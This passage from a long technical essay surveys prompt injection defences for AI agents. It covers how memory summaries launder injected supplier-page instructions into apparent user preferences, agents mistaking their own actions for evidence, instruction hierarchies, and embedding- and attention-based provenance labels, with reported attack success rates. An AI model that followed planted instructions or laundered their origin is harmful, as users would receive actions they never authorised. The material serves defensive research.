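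The larger limitation is that every prompt gave the reports' lineage, by listing which reports each one cited and stating whether its author had made a new measurement. A simple program could calculate every correct answer from the same text. The models therefore learned to use a lineage they were given, and the experiment did not test whether they could discover one. The supplier's page has no dependable list of citations, and a dishonest author can describe a copied claim as an independent check. Huang and colleagues point out that mistakes in either direction matter, because a model can count evidence twice by treating a relay as new, or lose evidence by treating a new observation as a relay.

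### How a summary removes the origin

An agent can erase its own record of where information came from. Long tasks overflow the context, so many agents condense what they have read into notes and retrieve the notes later. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls it "provenance loss" when information about a note's source or derivation is lost, and "laundering" when the rewritten note then appears to have a stronger role than its origin justifies.

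Suppose the supplier's page contains an instruction for AI agents to treat the supplier as the preferred choice, and the agent saves the note "The user prefers this supplier." The note contains no instruction for a filter to detect. It also doesn't record that it came from the page, so it looks like an evidence root from the user. If the agent opens the page again in a later session, the note and the page will seem to be two sources that agree.

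Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often summaries misrepresent the source of hostile text. Six open-weight models with up to 14 billion parameters summarised material that included hostile outside text. In tasks based on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and banking, the summaries presented outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or something like a confirmation in 96 to 100% of the hostile cases. In another set of cases, summaries written by the largest Qwen model tested led to an unauthorised action 93% of the time. A filter for injected prompts did not change that rate, because the summaries had already removed the wording the filter looked for.

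These models are small and old, and Xu and colleagues deliberately gave them no instruction to keep track of sources. That omission is realistic, though. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests a prompt, inspired by the memory product Mem0, that tells the model not to add provenance metadata. Laundering can also happen without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites work in which models writing memories recorded permissions that nobody had granted, even in harmless runs.

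Summaries also drop expressions of doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested Mem0 with four language models. With each model, Mem0 stored tentative claims as confident facts in at least four of five phrasings. Keeping an attribution such as "a user states" gave no protection, which fits Jhang's finding that vague attribution reduces a claim's influence only slightly. A useful note has to preserve both where a claim came from and how certain the original was.

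A later reader could try to estimate the lost links, but the estimates weaken with each summary. *MemLineage* (2026) tests a schedule in which the link to an outside source starts with a weight of 0.9 and loses 30% at every further step. The weight is 0.31 after four summaries and 0.22 after five, which is below the system's threshold of 0.3, so the fifth summary no longer counts as outside text. The weights came from a script, so they do not show how quickly a real model's estimates would fade. A recorded link does not weaken, because the fifth summary still derives from the page, just as the first does. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proves, within its own formal model, that the system must record a memory's origin when it writes the memory, because no later check of the content can replace that record.

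### Relays between agents

Teams of agents create longer chains, since each agent reads what the others have written. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) traced a true testimony and a false one through a group discussion. Of the agents that held only the true testimony after the first round, 83% had also acquired the false testimony by the second, but only 38% of those that began with the false testimony acquired the true one. By the third round, among agents that held only one of the two, the false testimony had a mean propagation depth of 2.7, compared with 1.3 for the true testimony. The false testimony came from the agent in the key role, which may partly explain why it spread more.

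A single model's stated beliefs also shift as text accumulates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after different tasks. Ten rounds of debate with another model shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs by 54.7% and Claude Sonnet 4's by 24.9%. Reading long documents shifted them by 13.5% and 18.4%, and web research by 1.7% and 10.6%. These models are more than a year old.

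Geng and colleagues had no Bayesian reference, so some of these changes may be reasonable responses to good arguments. Their debates also combine the effect of reading an opponent's arguments with the effect of having to defend an assigned side while the model's own arguments stayed in its context.

### Actions as interventions

An agent's own output needs separate treatment because the agent produced it without knowing the hidden facts it is trying to infer. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize.

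Now the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half. The model's choice is not evidence because, unlike the expert's, it was not caused by knowledge of where the prize is.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. To avoid it, the model must treat its own action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that the agent set the action itself without access to the hidden task θ. After an action a and its observed result o, the two treatments give

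p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The second formula omits p(a | θ), the evidence from the choice itself. It keeps the evidence from the result, so the agent can still learn from what its action causes. In Huang and colleagues' terms, an agent's action introduces no evidence root about the task, but the result may introduce one.

The difference can be large enough that a failure counts as evidence for the choice that failed. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by three. But a model that mistakes its own choice for the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so they double.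 If all five machines were equally likely to be the best at the start, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. In one simulated run, such a model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although another machine was the best.

### One mistaken action that confirms itself

Suppose a user asks an agent to "deal with" the morning's customer emails. Given the wording, the user wants drafts to check with probability 0.9 and wants the agent to send replies with probability 0.1. An assistant who knew the task was "send" would send any given reply with probability 0.8. One who knew the task was "draft" would send it by mistake with probability 0.05. The agent imitates the two assistants in proportion to the probability of each task, so it sends the first reply with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125.

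If the agent sends the reply and then treats this action as evidence, the odds of "send" rise by a factor of 0.8/0.05, or 16.

| Replies sent so far | Probability of "send" | Chance of sending the next reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 64% | 53% |
| 2 | 97% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 80% |

The user has given no further information. If the agent treats its actions as interventions, both figures stay in the first row until new information arrives, such as a complaint.

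This error doesn't show up in the average across runs. After the first email, the probability of "send" is 64% in runs where the agent sent the reply and 2.3% in the others, which averages to the original 10%. Falck and colleagues' martingale test checks whether the average stays constant, so a model could pass it and still become overconfident in individual runs.

Models show a similar pattern on long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors make further errors more likely. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only for tasks that do not depend on earlier turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), research on Qwen3 models found self-conditioning at every size tested, and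 letting the models reason removed it. Under the single-task model, past errors are evidence that the text is the kind that contains errors.

A model's reasoning is also part of its output, and it can mislead the model too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning claiming that a second look favoured another action. The model switched its preferred action in every case where it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A model needs the results of its earlier calculations, so it would not be sensible to remove all influence of past reasoning, but the model should use those results as calculations rather than as new observations.

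### Training on one's own actions

Language models learn mainly from text by other people, where earlier words are evidence of what the writer knew or wanted. This training gives a model no reason to treat its own words differently. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The agent acts, an expert who knows the task reveals what they would have done, and training rewards the agent for having given that action a high probability. The agent's own action stays in the context, so the agent learns to continue from it without treating it as the expert's.

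The method needs an expert who can respond to whatever the agent does. Recorded demonstrations do not provide this, because they show only what followed the expert's own choices. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives an example with a 15-digit binary padlock. The recorded experts know the code and open the lock on the first try. A model trained on these recordings can learn the ten digits that never change but has to guess the other five, and it then acts as though it had solved the puzzle. The paper tests whether further training on the model's own output reduces the delusion.

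The error matters little if the other evidence is clear. An explicit request to draft replies and send nothing would give other readings of the request almost no probability for an action to amplify. The error matters most when a request is vague, and an attacker can exploit that vagueness.

### An action prompted by injected text

If the odds against "recommend" are 99 to 1 before the agent reads the supplier's page, and the agent caps one author's influence with ρ at 0.5, the planted sentences can at most double the odds of "recommend", raising its probability to about 2%. When the agent then starts its answer, a promotional sentence has probability 0.8 under "recommend" and 0.05 under "summarise", as in the email example.

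If the agent happens to write one promotional sentence and reads it as evidence, the probability of "recommend" rises to 24%. A second sentence raises it to 84%. The supplier could not have done this by adding text to the page. The cap does not apply to the agent's sentences because they carry the assistant tag and appear to come from a source unconnected to the supplier.

The effect is greatest for attacks that need several steps. Suppose the attacker wants five such actions in a row and nothing informative happens in between. An agent that treats its own actions as evidence completes all five about once in 154 runs. An agent that treats them as interventions does so about once in 870,000 runs, because each step has to go wrong separately. The drawback is that an agent that never commits to a task may switch between two readings of a vague request. It can avoid this by getting real evidence,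 most simply by asking the user.

An agent can treat its action as an intervention and still remember what led to it. If the agent saves a note about the page and the page then drops out of the context, the note is the only remaining evidence of what the page contained. The agent should read the note as a relay that has the same roots as the page and adds none. The same applies to a promotional sentence that the page prompted the agent to write.

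The results of the agent's actions need the same care. If the agent opens the supplier's order form, the form is a new observation, but the supplier wrote it and it gives no evidence about whether the user wants to order. If the user sees the form and approves the order, the approval is new evidence originating with the user.

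## Evidence versus authority in instruction hierarchies

A user's approval of an order is evidence of what the user wants, and it also permits the agent to place the order. The order form cannot give that permission, however accurate it is. A source's authority to instruct the agent therefore cannot be expressed as a level of reliability, which measures only how much to believe the source.

A weather service is reliable about tomorrow's weather but has no authority over the agent. The agent should believe its storm forecast but need not follow an instruction on the same page to buy a subscription. A user has authority but may still be wrong. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to a city with no airport, the request sets the agent's task, but the agent should correct the mistake rather than adopt it.

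| Source | What it may be reliable about | Authority over the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weather service | Tomorrow's weather | None |
| Supplier's page | Products and delivery terms | None |
| User | What the user wants, and some facts | Sets the task, within the operator's limits |
| Permission checker | Who may do what | Can block an action, if the operator gives it that role |

The two properties can also fail separately. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent could ignore a request in a document to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the task.

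### A causal graph of requests and pages

The distinction follows from how the two texts come about. In the simplest version of the supplier example, the causes are

user's aim (U) → request

state of the world (W) → page ← author's aims (A)

U is the task that the agent has to infer. W includes facts such as how long deliveries take. Nothing connects the two lines, so the joint probability is a product of separate factors:

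p(U, W, A, request, page) = p(U) × p(W) × p(A) × p(request | U) × p(page | W, A)

To infer the user's aim, the agent sums over W and A. The factors for the page then add up to a constant that is the same for every aim, which leaves

p(U | request, page) ∝ p(U) × p(request | U)

The page has dropped out. Its likelihood ratio for "recommend" against "summarise" is exactly 1, whatever it contains and however long it is.

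The same page is still evidence about its author and the world. If, for illustration, 1% of suppliers with good service and 4% of suppliers with poor service plant instructions for AI agents, a planted instruction has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of poor service. This ratio counts against the supplier and leaves the task unchanged, whereas in the earlier calculation with ten planted sentences, a ratio of 4 counted towards "recommend".

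An agent needs both inferences to decide what to do. It should choose the action with the highest value of

Σ p(U | request) × p(W | page) × value(action, U, W)

where the sum runs over the possible aims and states of the world. The page can therefore change the agent's action without changing its task. If the user needs goods in two weeks and the page gives a delivery time of six, the agent should mention it. A rule that tool text must never affect actions would make tools useless. Ye and colleagues state the intended arrangement more accurately: tool outputs "should inform but not command".

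### What the choice of a page reveals

The graph treats the page as given, but the user often chose it, and that choice depends on the user's aim. For example, a project folder may include a file of deployment steps. If 90% of users who want to deploy the program would point the agent to this file, compared with 30% of those who want an overview of the project, the choice favours deployment over an overview by a likelihood ratio of 3. This evidence comes from the user's behaviour and counts once, and the file's author cannot increase it by writing more.

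The file's contents can also be evidence of the user's aim if the user knew them. A user who has read several files and picks one has chosen it partly for what it contains, so the contents and the user's aim are both causes of the choice. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and learning its value makes the causes dependent on each other, even if they were independent before.

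This effect is limited to what the user had seen. A buyer who opens a supplier's page from a search result has seen a title and perhaps two lines of text. Only these could have influenced the choice, so once the agent has accounted for them, the rest of the page again has a likelihood ratio of 1. The planted sentences are normally in the part the buyer has not read.

The assumption that the text is independent of the user's task fails more seriously if the author knew what the user wanted. Notes that the user wrote yesterday, or a brief that a colleague prepared for this job, are genuine evidence about the task. An attacker who adapts a page to the user's request also makes the text depend on the task, but does so to mislead. A likelihood ratio of 1 is therefore a good default for text by strangers, but not for all text that arrives under a tool tag.

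### Delegation

Users also ask agents to follow the steps in a file. The steps then become part of the task, although their author may never have heard of the user. Treating them as evidence would misdescribe the situation, because the user's aim is already clear. It contains a blank that the file fills in:

task = "carry out the steps in F", where F is the text of the file

The file's authority comes entirely from the request. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle conflicting instructions, distinguishes content supplied for a task from authority delegated to govern it. A system may require an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker before it acts, and that requirement gives the checker its authority. A document that merely claims to contain an authoritative decision gains no authority by arriving in a tool response.

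*DelegateGuard* (2026) studies agents that hand subtasks to other agents. In its scheme, each step of delegation can narrow the authority passed on but cannot add to it. Under this rule, a file of installation steps can direct the installation but cannot authorise a payment that the user never mentioned.

A language model still has to infer the limits of the authority it is given. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) compares an AI agent to an agent in law, who acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control. Conventional software precisely defines what each role may do, but users grant authority to a language model in ordinary sentences, which are often ambiguous. For example, "Follow the steps in this file" may or may not cover deleting the old version of a program.

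The agent has to use the request and what it knows about the user to infer how much authority the user has granted. If a stranger writes in the file that the user has approved everything, that claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 by the causal graph argument, so it should not change the agent's inference. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a similar rule that the model should not let lower-level content, including its own earlier messages, influence how it interprets higher-level principles.

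Reliability still matters when a user has clearly delegated authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to follow new security procedures on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page. The user meant to delegate to the IT department, not to the attacker. The assistant should notice that some steps would weaken security and ask for confirmation.

A rough calculation supports this. If an attacker has altered 1% of such pages, and a step that weakens security appears in half of the altered pages and 0.1% of the genuine ones, then finding such a step raises the probability that the page was altered from 1% to 83%. Answering the question takes the user a few seconds, while a wrong guess could compromise the company's accounts.

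### Why strict priority is not a matter of weights

An operator who forbids refunds above a certain amount wants the rule to hold however often a customer asks for an exception. Giving the operator's text a larger weight does not guarantee this, because enough opposing passages of any fixed positive weight will outweigh it. If the operator's instruction has a weight of 1,000 and each opposing passage has a weight of 1, then 1,001 passages are enough. A larger ratio only raises the number of passages needed.

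With several levels, the weights become unreasonably large. Suppose there are five levels with at most 99 instructions in each. For one instruction to outweigh everything below it, the weights have to be at least 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million, which are the place values of a number in base 100. Even with these weights, 101 instructions at the lowest level would outweigh one from the level above.

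Limiting the total weight of the passages can avoid the problem. If successive passages had weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their sum would stay below 2. The cap on one author's influence limits evidence in a similar way. But a limit protects a request only if the odds in favour of the intended task are greater than the factor by which the text can shift them. If a vague request leaves odds of 5 to 1 in favour of "summarise", text that can multiply the odds of "recommend" by up to 10 can still make "recommend" more likely. The limit also has to apply to all the low-ranking text combined, since an attacker may pretend to be many authors.

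The remaining option is to give lower-ranking text zero weight wherever it conflicts with a higher instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) expresses this as a filter:

active instructions = all instructions − {i : some instruction j outranks i and conflicts with it}

The formula contains no weights, and it removes all conflicting requests, however many there are. A request also counts as conflicting if it calls for action outside the scope that a higher-ranking principal has authorised. Without that condition, the formula would let through a planted instruction that didn't contradict anything the user had said.

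Taken literally, the formula lets a cancelled instruction still cancel others. For example, a platform might guarantee users a human contact on request, an operator might forbid the agent to provide one, and a user might ask for one. The platform's rule cancels the operator's, but the operator's rule still cancels the user's request. The wording of OpenAI's Model Spec avoids this problem by letting only an *applicable* higher-level instruction cancel a lower one.

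A filter also has to identify the rank of each instruction. If a model has a 1% chance of mistaking each planted passage for the user's words, and the mistakes are independent, it will mistake at least one of 200 passages 87% of the time. Copies of one passage would probably produce correlated mistakes, so the true figure may be lower. Either way, a rule of strict priority does not guarantee that the model will always favor higher-ranked instructions, because the number of passages can matter again when their source is uncertain.

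### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, introduced the trained version of this idea at OpenAI. They compared language models to a computer on which every program runs with full access to the machine. In their hierarchy, the application developer's system message outranks the user's messages, which outrank third-party content. A lower-ranking instruction is *aligned* if it serves the same goals as the higher ones. It is *misaligned* if it opposes those goals or is unrelated to them, and the model should then ignore it, or refuse if it cannot proceed otherwise.

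Wallace and colleagues trained the model to follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the top level. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing them, which they call "context ignorance". In Bayesian terms, this trains the model to give those instructions a likelihood ratio of 1 for the task.

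They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a copy trained only on ordinary tasks. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack absent from the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. Describing the hierarchy in a system message was much less effective than training. The trained model followed compatible instructions nearly as well as the comparison model on most tests, but did worse on two tests of harmless requests that resembled attacks.

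Wallace and colleagues' training data counted every instruction met while browsing as misaligned, even those that were aligned by their own definition, such as a link inviting readers to click for the score of a game the user asked about. This is a safe default for strangers' text, but it rules out delegation, because a model that never follows instructions in tool output cannot carry out the steps in a file. They listed this treatment of browsing instructions as something to refine.

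Later work has added levels and changed the training method. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about how instructions relate before it acts on them. Another model rewrote half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, so the trained model had to compare the two to earn its reward. The experiments had only two levels, system and user.

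*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels of instructions: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data and tool outputs. The model therefore has ten pairs of levels to learn. When instructions from two levels conflict, it should follow the one from the higher level. Otherwise, it should follow both.

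Following lower-ranked instructions unless they conflict with higher-ranked ones is risky at the lowest level. If a user asks for a summary of a supplier's page and the page tells the model to recommend that supplier, the model could do both without violating the priority order, at least on a narrow reading of conflict. If the page had no authority, rather than the lowest rank, the model would follow its instructions only if somebody delegated authority to it.

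### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's specification has moved towards the stricter treatment. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, summarises the 2024 version's order as platform, developer, user and tool, which gives tools a rank. That version also required models to treat instructions in tool outputs, attachments and quoted text as information rather than instructions. The October 2025 version gives the following order.

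| Level of authority | Where its instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
| Developer | Developer messages and some of OpenAI's defaults |
| User | User messages and some of OpenAI's defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI's weakest defaults, which context alone can override |
| No authority | Assistant and tool messages, and quoted or untrusted text in other messages |

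OpenAI's instructions are therefore at both the top and the bottom of the order of authority. OpenAI explains that a user who asks for a rude joke at their own expense can override its policy against abuse, because the policy has lower authority than the request. The model's own messages have no authority, which fits the earlier argument that an agent's actions should not count as evidence of what the user wants.

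To apply the order, the model collects all possible instructions, then discards any that conflict with an applicable higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. It leaves out text in the bottom row unless that text has been delegated authority.

The hierarchy's weak point is the user message, because an article pasted there without quotation marks is plain text, and any instructions in it start with the user's authority. The Model Spec relies on judgement instead of rank in this case. If the origin of an instruction is unclear, the assistant should ask before doing anything consequential. In OpenAI's example, the assistant summarises the pasted article and asks whether the user meant the odd request at the end.

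OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere also offer system messages, but a separate slot for the developer's instructions does not ensure that a model prioritizes them.

### How well models follow the order

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from 2024 on conflicting requirements that a program can check. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. They combined 100 writing tasks with six kinds of conflict and gave each requirement priority in turn, which produced 1,200 cases. The table shows how often the models obeyed a requirement given on its own, and how often they obeyed the higher-ranking requirement in a conflict.

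| Model | One requirement, no conflict | Priority set by system message | System message adds "You must always follow this constraint" | Priority stated in words, with numbered constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
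| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |

The scoring in the third column is somewhat stricter than it looks, since a response that tried to satisfy both sides usually counted as obeying neither. The last column is more informative. It shows that all six models were much better at following an order of priority when the prompt spelled it out, and in most cases they did at least as well when the explanation was in the user message instead of the system message. The models could resolve a conflict when they knew the ranks, but the role tags did little to convey those ranks. The role probes described earlier also showed that written claims can outweigh tags.

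The models' existing tendencies often determined which instruction they followed. When neither instruction had priority, all six tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals, and to write more than ten sentences rather than fewer than five. On Geng and colleagues' scale, the preference for one side of a conflict often exceeded 0.5, meaning the model followed that side more than three times as often as the other.

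A weighted sum would produce this pattern. If habit favours lowercase by 20 to 1 and rank favours the system message by 5 to 1, a model will obey a system message that asks for lowercase 99% of the time and one that asks for capitals only 20% of the time. In a strict hierarchy, habit would make no difference. The results fit weighing better than filtering, although a model that sometimes failed to detect the conflict could produce a similar mixture.

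Mentioning the conflict did help in OpenAI's models, which had received instruction-hierarchy training. GPT-4o did so in 12% of its responses, and in those it followed the lower-ranking requirement less than 1% of the time, though about half of those responses still satisfied neither requirement. The Llama models mentioned conflicts more often but frequently followed the user's requirement anyway. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict did not consistently improve its performance on the other two.

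These models are about two years old, and the tests involved a single exchange with no attacker. More recent work suggests the problem has persisted, at least in open-weight models. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before any intervention, some of these models followed the higher-ranking requirement in under 18% of cases.

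Zeng and colleagues looked for attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in which lower-ranking text influenced the first word of the answer more than higher-ranking text did. They then scaled up what those heads carried from the higher-ranking text and scaled down the rest. Accuracy rose to as much as 92% without retraining. This shows that the relevant instruction was available to the models but had too little influence. Because scaling only changes the weights, a long enough stretch of lower-ranking text might still outweigh the higher-ranking text unless its factor is zero.

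There is less public evidence about the most recent commercial models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 showed improved resistance to direct prompt injection. Wang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts that bypass roles, so it is unclear from this result whether GPT-5.6 learned the order of priority among instructions or only the wording of attacks.

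### Trust in content and rank in command

One objection to a single ordering of roles is that it uses one label for two properties, authority and reliability. The tool role covers both the result of a calculation, which is almost certainly correct, and a stranger's web page, which may be false. Neither has authority, but they deserve very different degrees of belief. A model that learns from ordinary examples that tool results are usually right may come to treat all tool output as reliable, and training it to ignore instructions in that output does not correct this. The opposite error is to accept the user's mistakes because the user ranks high.

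Experiments on delegation show that evidence and authority are hard to separate in practice. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) gave agents a claim that was true in one version of a task and false in another, and the agents could see nothing that distinguished the versions. In the false version, adding authenticated delegation to the claim increased how often a Claude model chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points, and how often Nvidia's Nemotron did by 33 to 38 points. The increases in the true version were similar. The credentials made the models rely on the claim more without helping them tell whether it was true.

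This need not be a mistake. Authentication cannot establish whether a claim is true, but relying more on authenticated sources is reasonable if they are usually right. The experiment also presented the sender's verified identity and delegated authority together, so it cannot show which of them the models responded to. In a second experiment, adding a provenance cue to an unsigned claim reduced the rate at which Nemotron chose the protected action from 50% to 0% when the claim was false, but also reduced it by 57 percentage points when the claim was true. The cue made the model less willing to act without making it better at judging claims.

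One remedy is to give each passage two labels, one for its source and one for whether to trust it. If the second label could only be "trusted" or "untrusted", it would add little, because a cautious application would mark almost everything from a tool as untrusted. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) instead attaches a numbered privilege to any stretch of text, so a single message can contain instructions of different ranks, and the number of ranks has no fixed limit. This solves the problem of coarse roles but still ranks all text on one scale.

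*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) goes further towards separating the two properties. Its system, AuthorityFlow, divides tool output into spans with a uniform origin and rates each span's basic trustworthiness as high, low or unknown. It then decides, for the task at hand, which facts each span may settle:

A_T(r, f) = 1 if span r may support fact f under task T

An agent may be permitted to rely on a source for one fact but not for another. If the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice, the agent may use the supplier's page to determine which products the invoice covers, but it has to take the bank account from the records of the user's company. A ranking of sources by trust cannot express this, because the right source depends on the fact.

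The single ordering is practical because an application can mechanically rank a passage by the channel it came through, but can seldom check whether the passage is true. This is a reason to keep authority and reliability separate. The application would set authority as a label based on the principals' instructions, and the model would estimate reliability and revise that estimate for each source and question. If one number combined the two, an attacker could gain the authority to give instructions by building a record of accurate statements.

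## Enforcing provenance in the architecture and the surrounding system

An authority label protects an agent only if something enforces it. Hierarchy training relies on the model to enforce the label, but the model may learn to recognize the wording of attacks instead. Developers can also build the label into the network's calculations, screen text and actions for undue influence, or design the application so that the planning component never reads untrusted text. Each approach supplies a different term in the formal account.

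| Approach | Term it supplies | Intended effect on the supplier's page |
|---|---|---|
| Labels inside the network | The probability of each source, given the tag and the text | The label settles who wrote the page, whatever its style |
| Screening | A limit on how far one passage can shift the odds | Planted sentences have little influence on what the agent does |
| System design | The probability of the user's aim, given the request alone | The page cannot change the task |

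### Separate embeddings for instructions and data

A language model first converts each token into a vector, called an embedding. A word has the same embedding in the user's request as on a stranger's web page. Only the few tokens of the role tag differ, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal is likely to fade in long contexts. Their remedy adds a label to every token:

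input vector = token embedding + segment embedding

During fine-tuning, the model learns four segment embeddings, one each for system text, user text, data and the model's output. At 4,096 entries each, they add only 16,384 parameters to a model with billions.

In the earlier example where wording outweighed a tool tag after 73 tokens, the tag counted only once. If every token carries a label, the evidence from the labels can also grow with the length of the passage. If each label favours a web author by a factor of 1.2, wording that favours the user by a factor of 1.1 per token never outweighs the labels. An ideal reader would learn nothing more from repeats of the same label, but a network that adds up cues might rely on it more.

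Wu and colleagues report average gains in robustness of up to 15.75% on a test of indirect prompt injection, and up to 18.68% on a broader test that included direct injection and harmful requests. The models followed ordinary instructions as well as before or slightly better.

*ASIDE* uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. It takes the entries of each data token's embedding in pairs and turns (a, b) into (−b, a). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, so the first layer can distinguish data from instructions. *ASIDE* then fine-tunes models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples, none of which contain attacks.

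The rotation raised scores on Zverev and colleagues' separation measure by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with ordinary models given the same training. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Ordinary performance hardly changed, except that Mistral 7B did worse on one of the two measures.

In the same comparison, segment embeddings gave almost no more protection than the ordinary models had. Those models already had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining them, which may account for some of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues. Each team's results favour its own method. The remaining 28% also shows that a network can follow text it should only process, even when a clear label is available to it.

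### Provenance-Aware Transformers

*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) uses labels to limit how much the model reads from each source. Its Provenance-Aware Transformers use four labels: operator, the model's own output, user or other trusted text, and untrusted outside text. The application assigns a label to every token, and the network adds a matching origin embedding to the token's vector. A learned scale factor keeps later layers from diluting this signal.

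The main change is to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier tokens. When the model processes token i, it gives each token j a score, and the weight of token j is proportional to the exponential of that score. The new score is

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term is the usual measure of how relevant token j is to token i. The second term, B, depends only on their labels, rᵢ and rⱼ. At the start of security training, B is zero for most pairs but strongly negative when the model's own tokens or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. A penalty of 5, for example, would multiply an untrusted token's weight by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007.

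Training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 examples of conversation, exam questions, mathematics and code to teach the model to work with the new components. The second uses 60,200 examples, of which about 24,000 contain a planted instruction that the model is trained to ignore. The table shows attack success against Llama 3 8B on three kinds of task absent from the second stage, and for an attack optimised with full access to the model's weights.

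| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning without the new components | Provenance-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification tasks | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| A second, smaller classification set | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Mathematics problems | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Optimised attack | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |

The attention penalty provides nearly all of this protection. When Zhang and colleagues set it to zero in the trained model, attack success on the three unfamiliar tasks rose to between 68% and 90%, far above the undefended model's rates.

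These results depend on unusually precise labels. In the training examples, only the planted instruction is labelled untrusted, and the surrounding document counts as trusted. To label a web page this precisely, an application would first have to identify the planted sentences. An application that couldn't do this would have to label the supplier's whole page untrusted, and the model would then have trouble reading the text it was asked to summarise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses legitimate text labelled untrusted as strongly as it suppresses an attack.

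The test of ordinary usefulness does not measure this drawback, because it consists of 805 open-ended requests. A judge preferred the protected model's answers to the original's 43% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, where 50% means equal quality. Llama's figure was 48.8%, compared with 58.1% after the same security training without the new components. Skipping the first training stage left attack success almost unchanged but reduced Llama's figure to 28.7%.

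A finite penalty also only reduces the attention each untrusted token receives, so enough untrusted tokens can still receive most of it. Suppose the penalty is 5 and all tokens would otherwise have equal scores. With 100 trusted tokens in the context, 1,000 untrusted tokens would receive 6% of the attention, and 100,000 would receive 87%. This is only an illustration, since relevance scores vary and training can make the penalty larger. But the training sequences had at most 2,048 tokens, so the method is untested on the long contexts where the number of untrusted tokens matters most.

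### PIPES and text that exceeds its role

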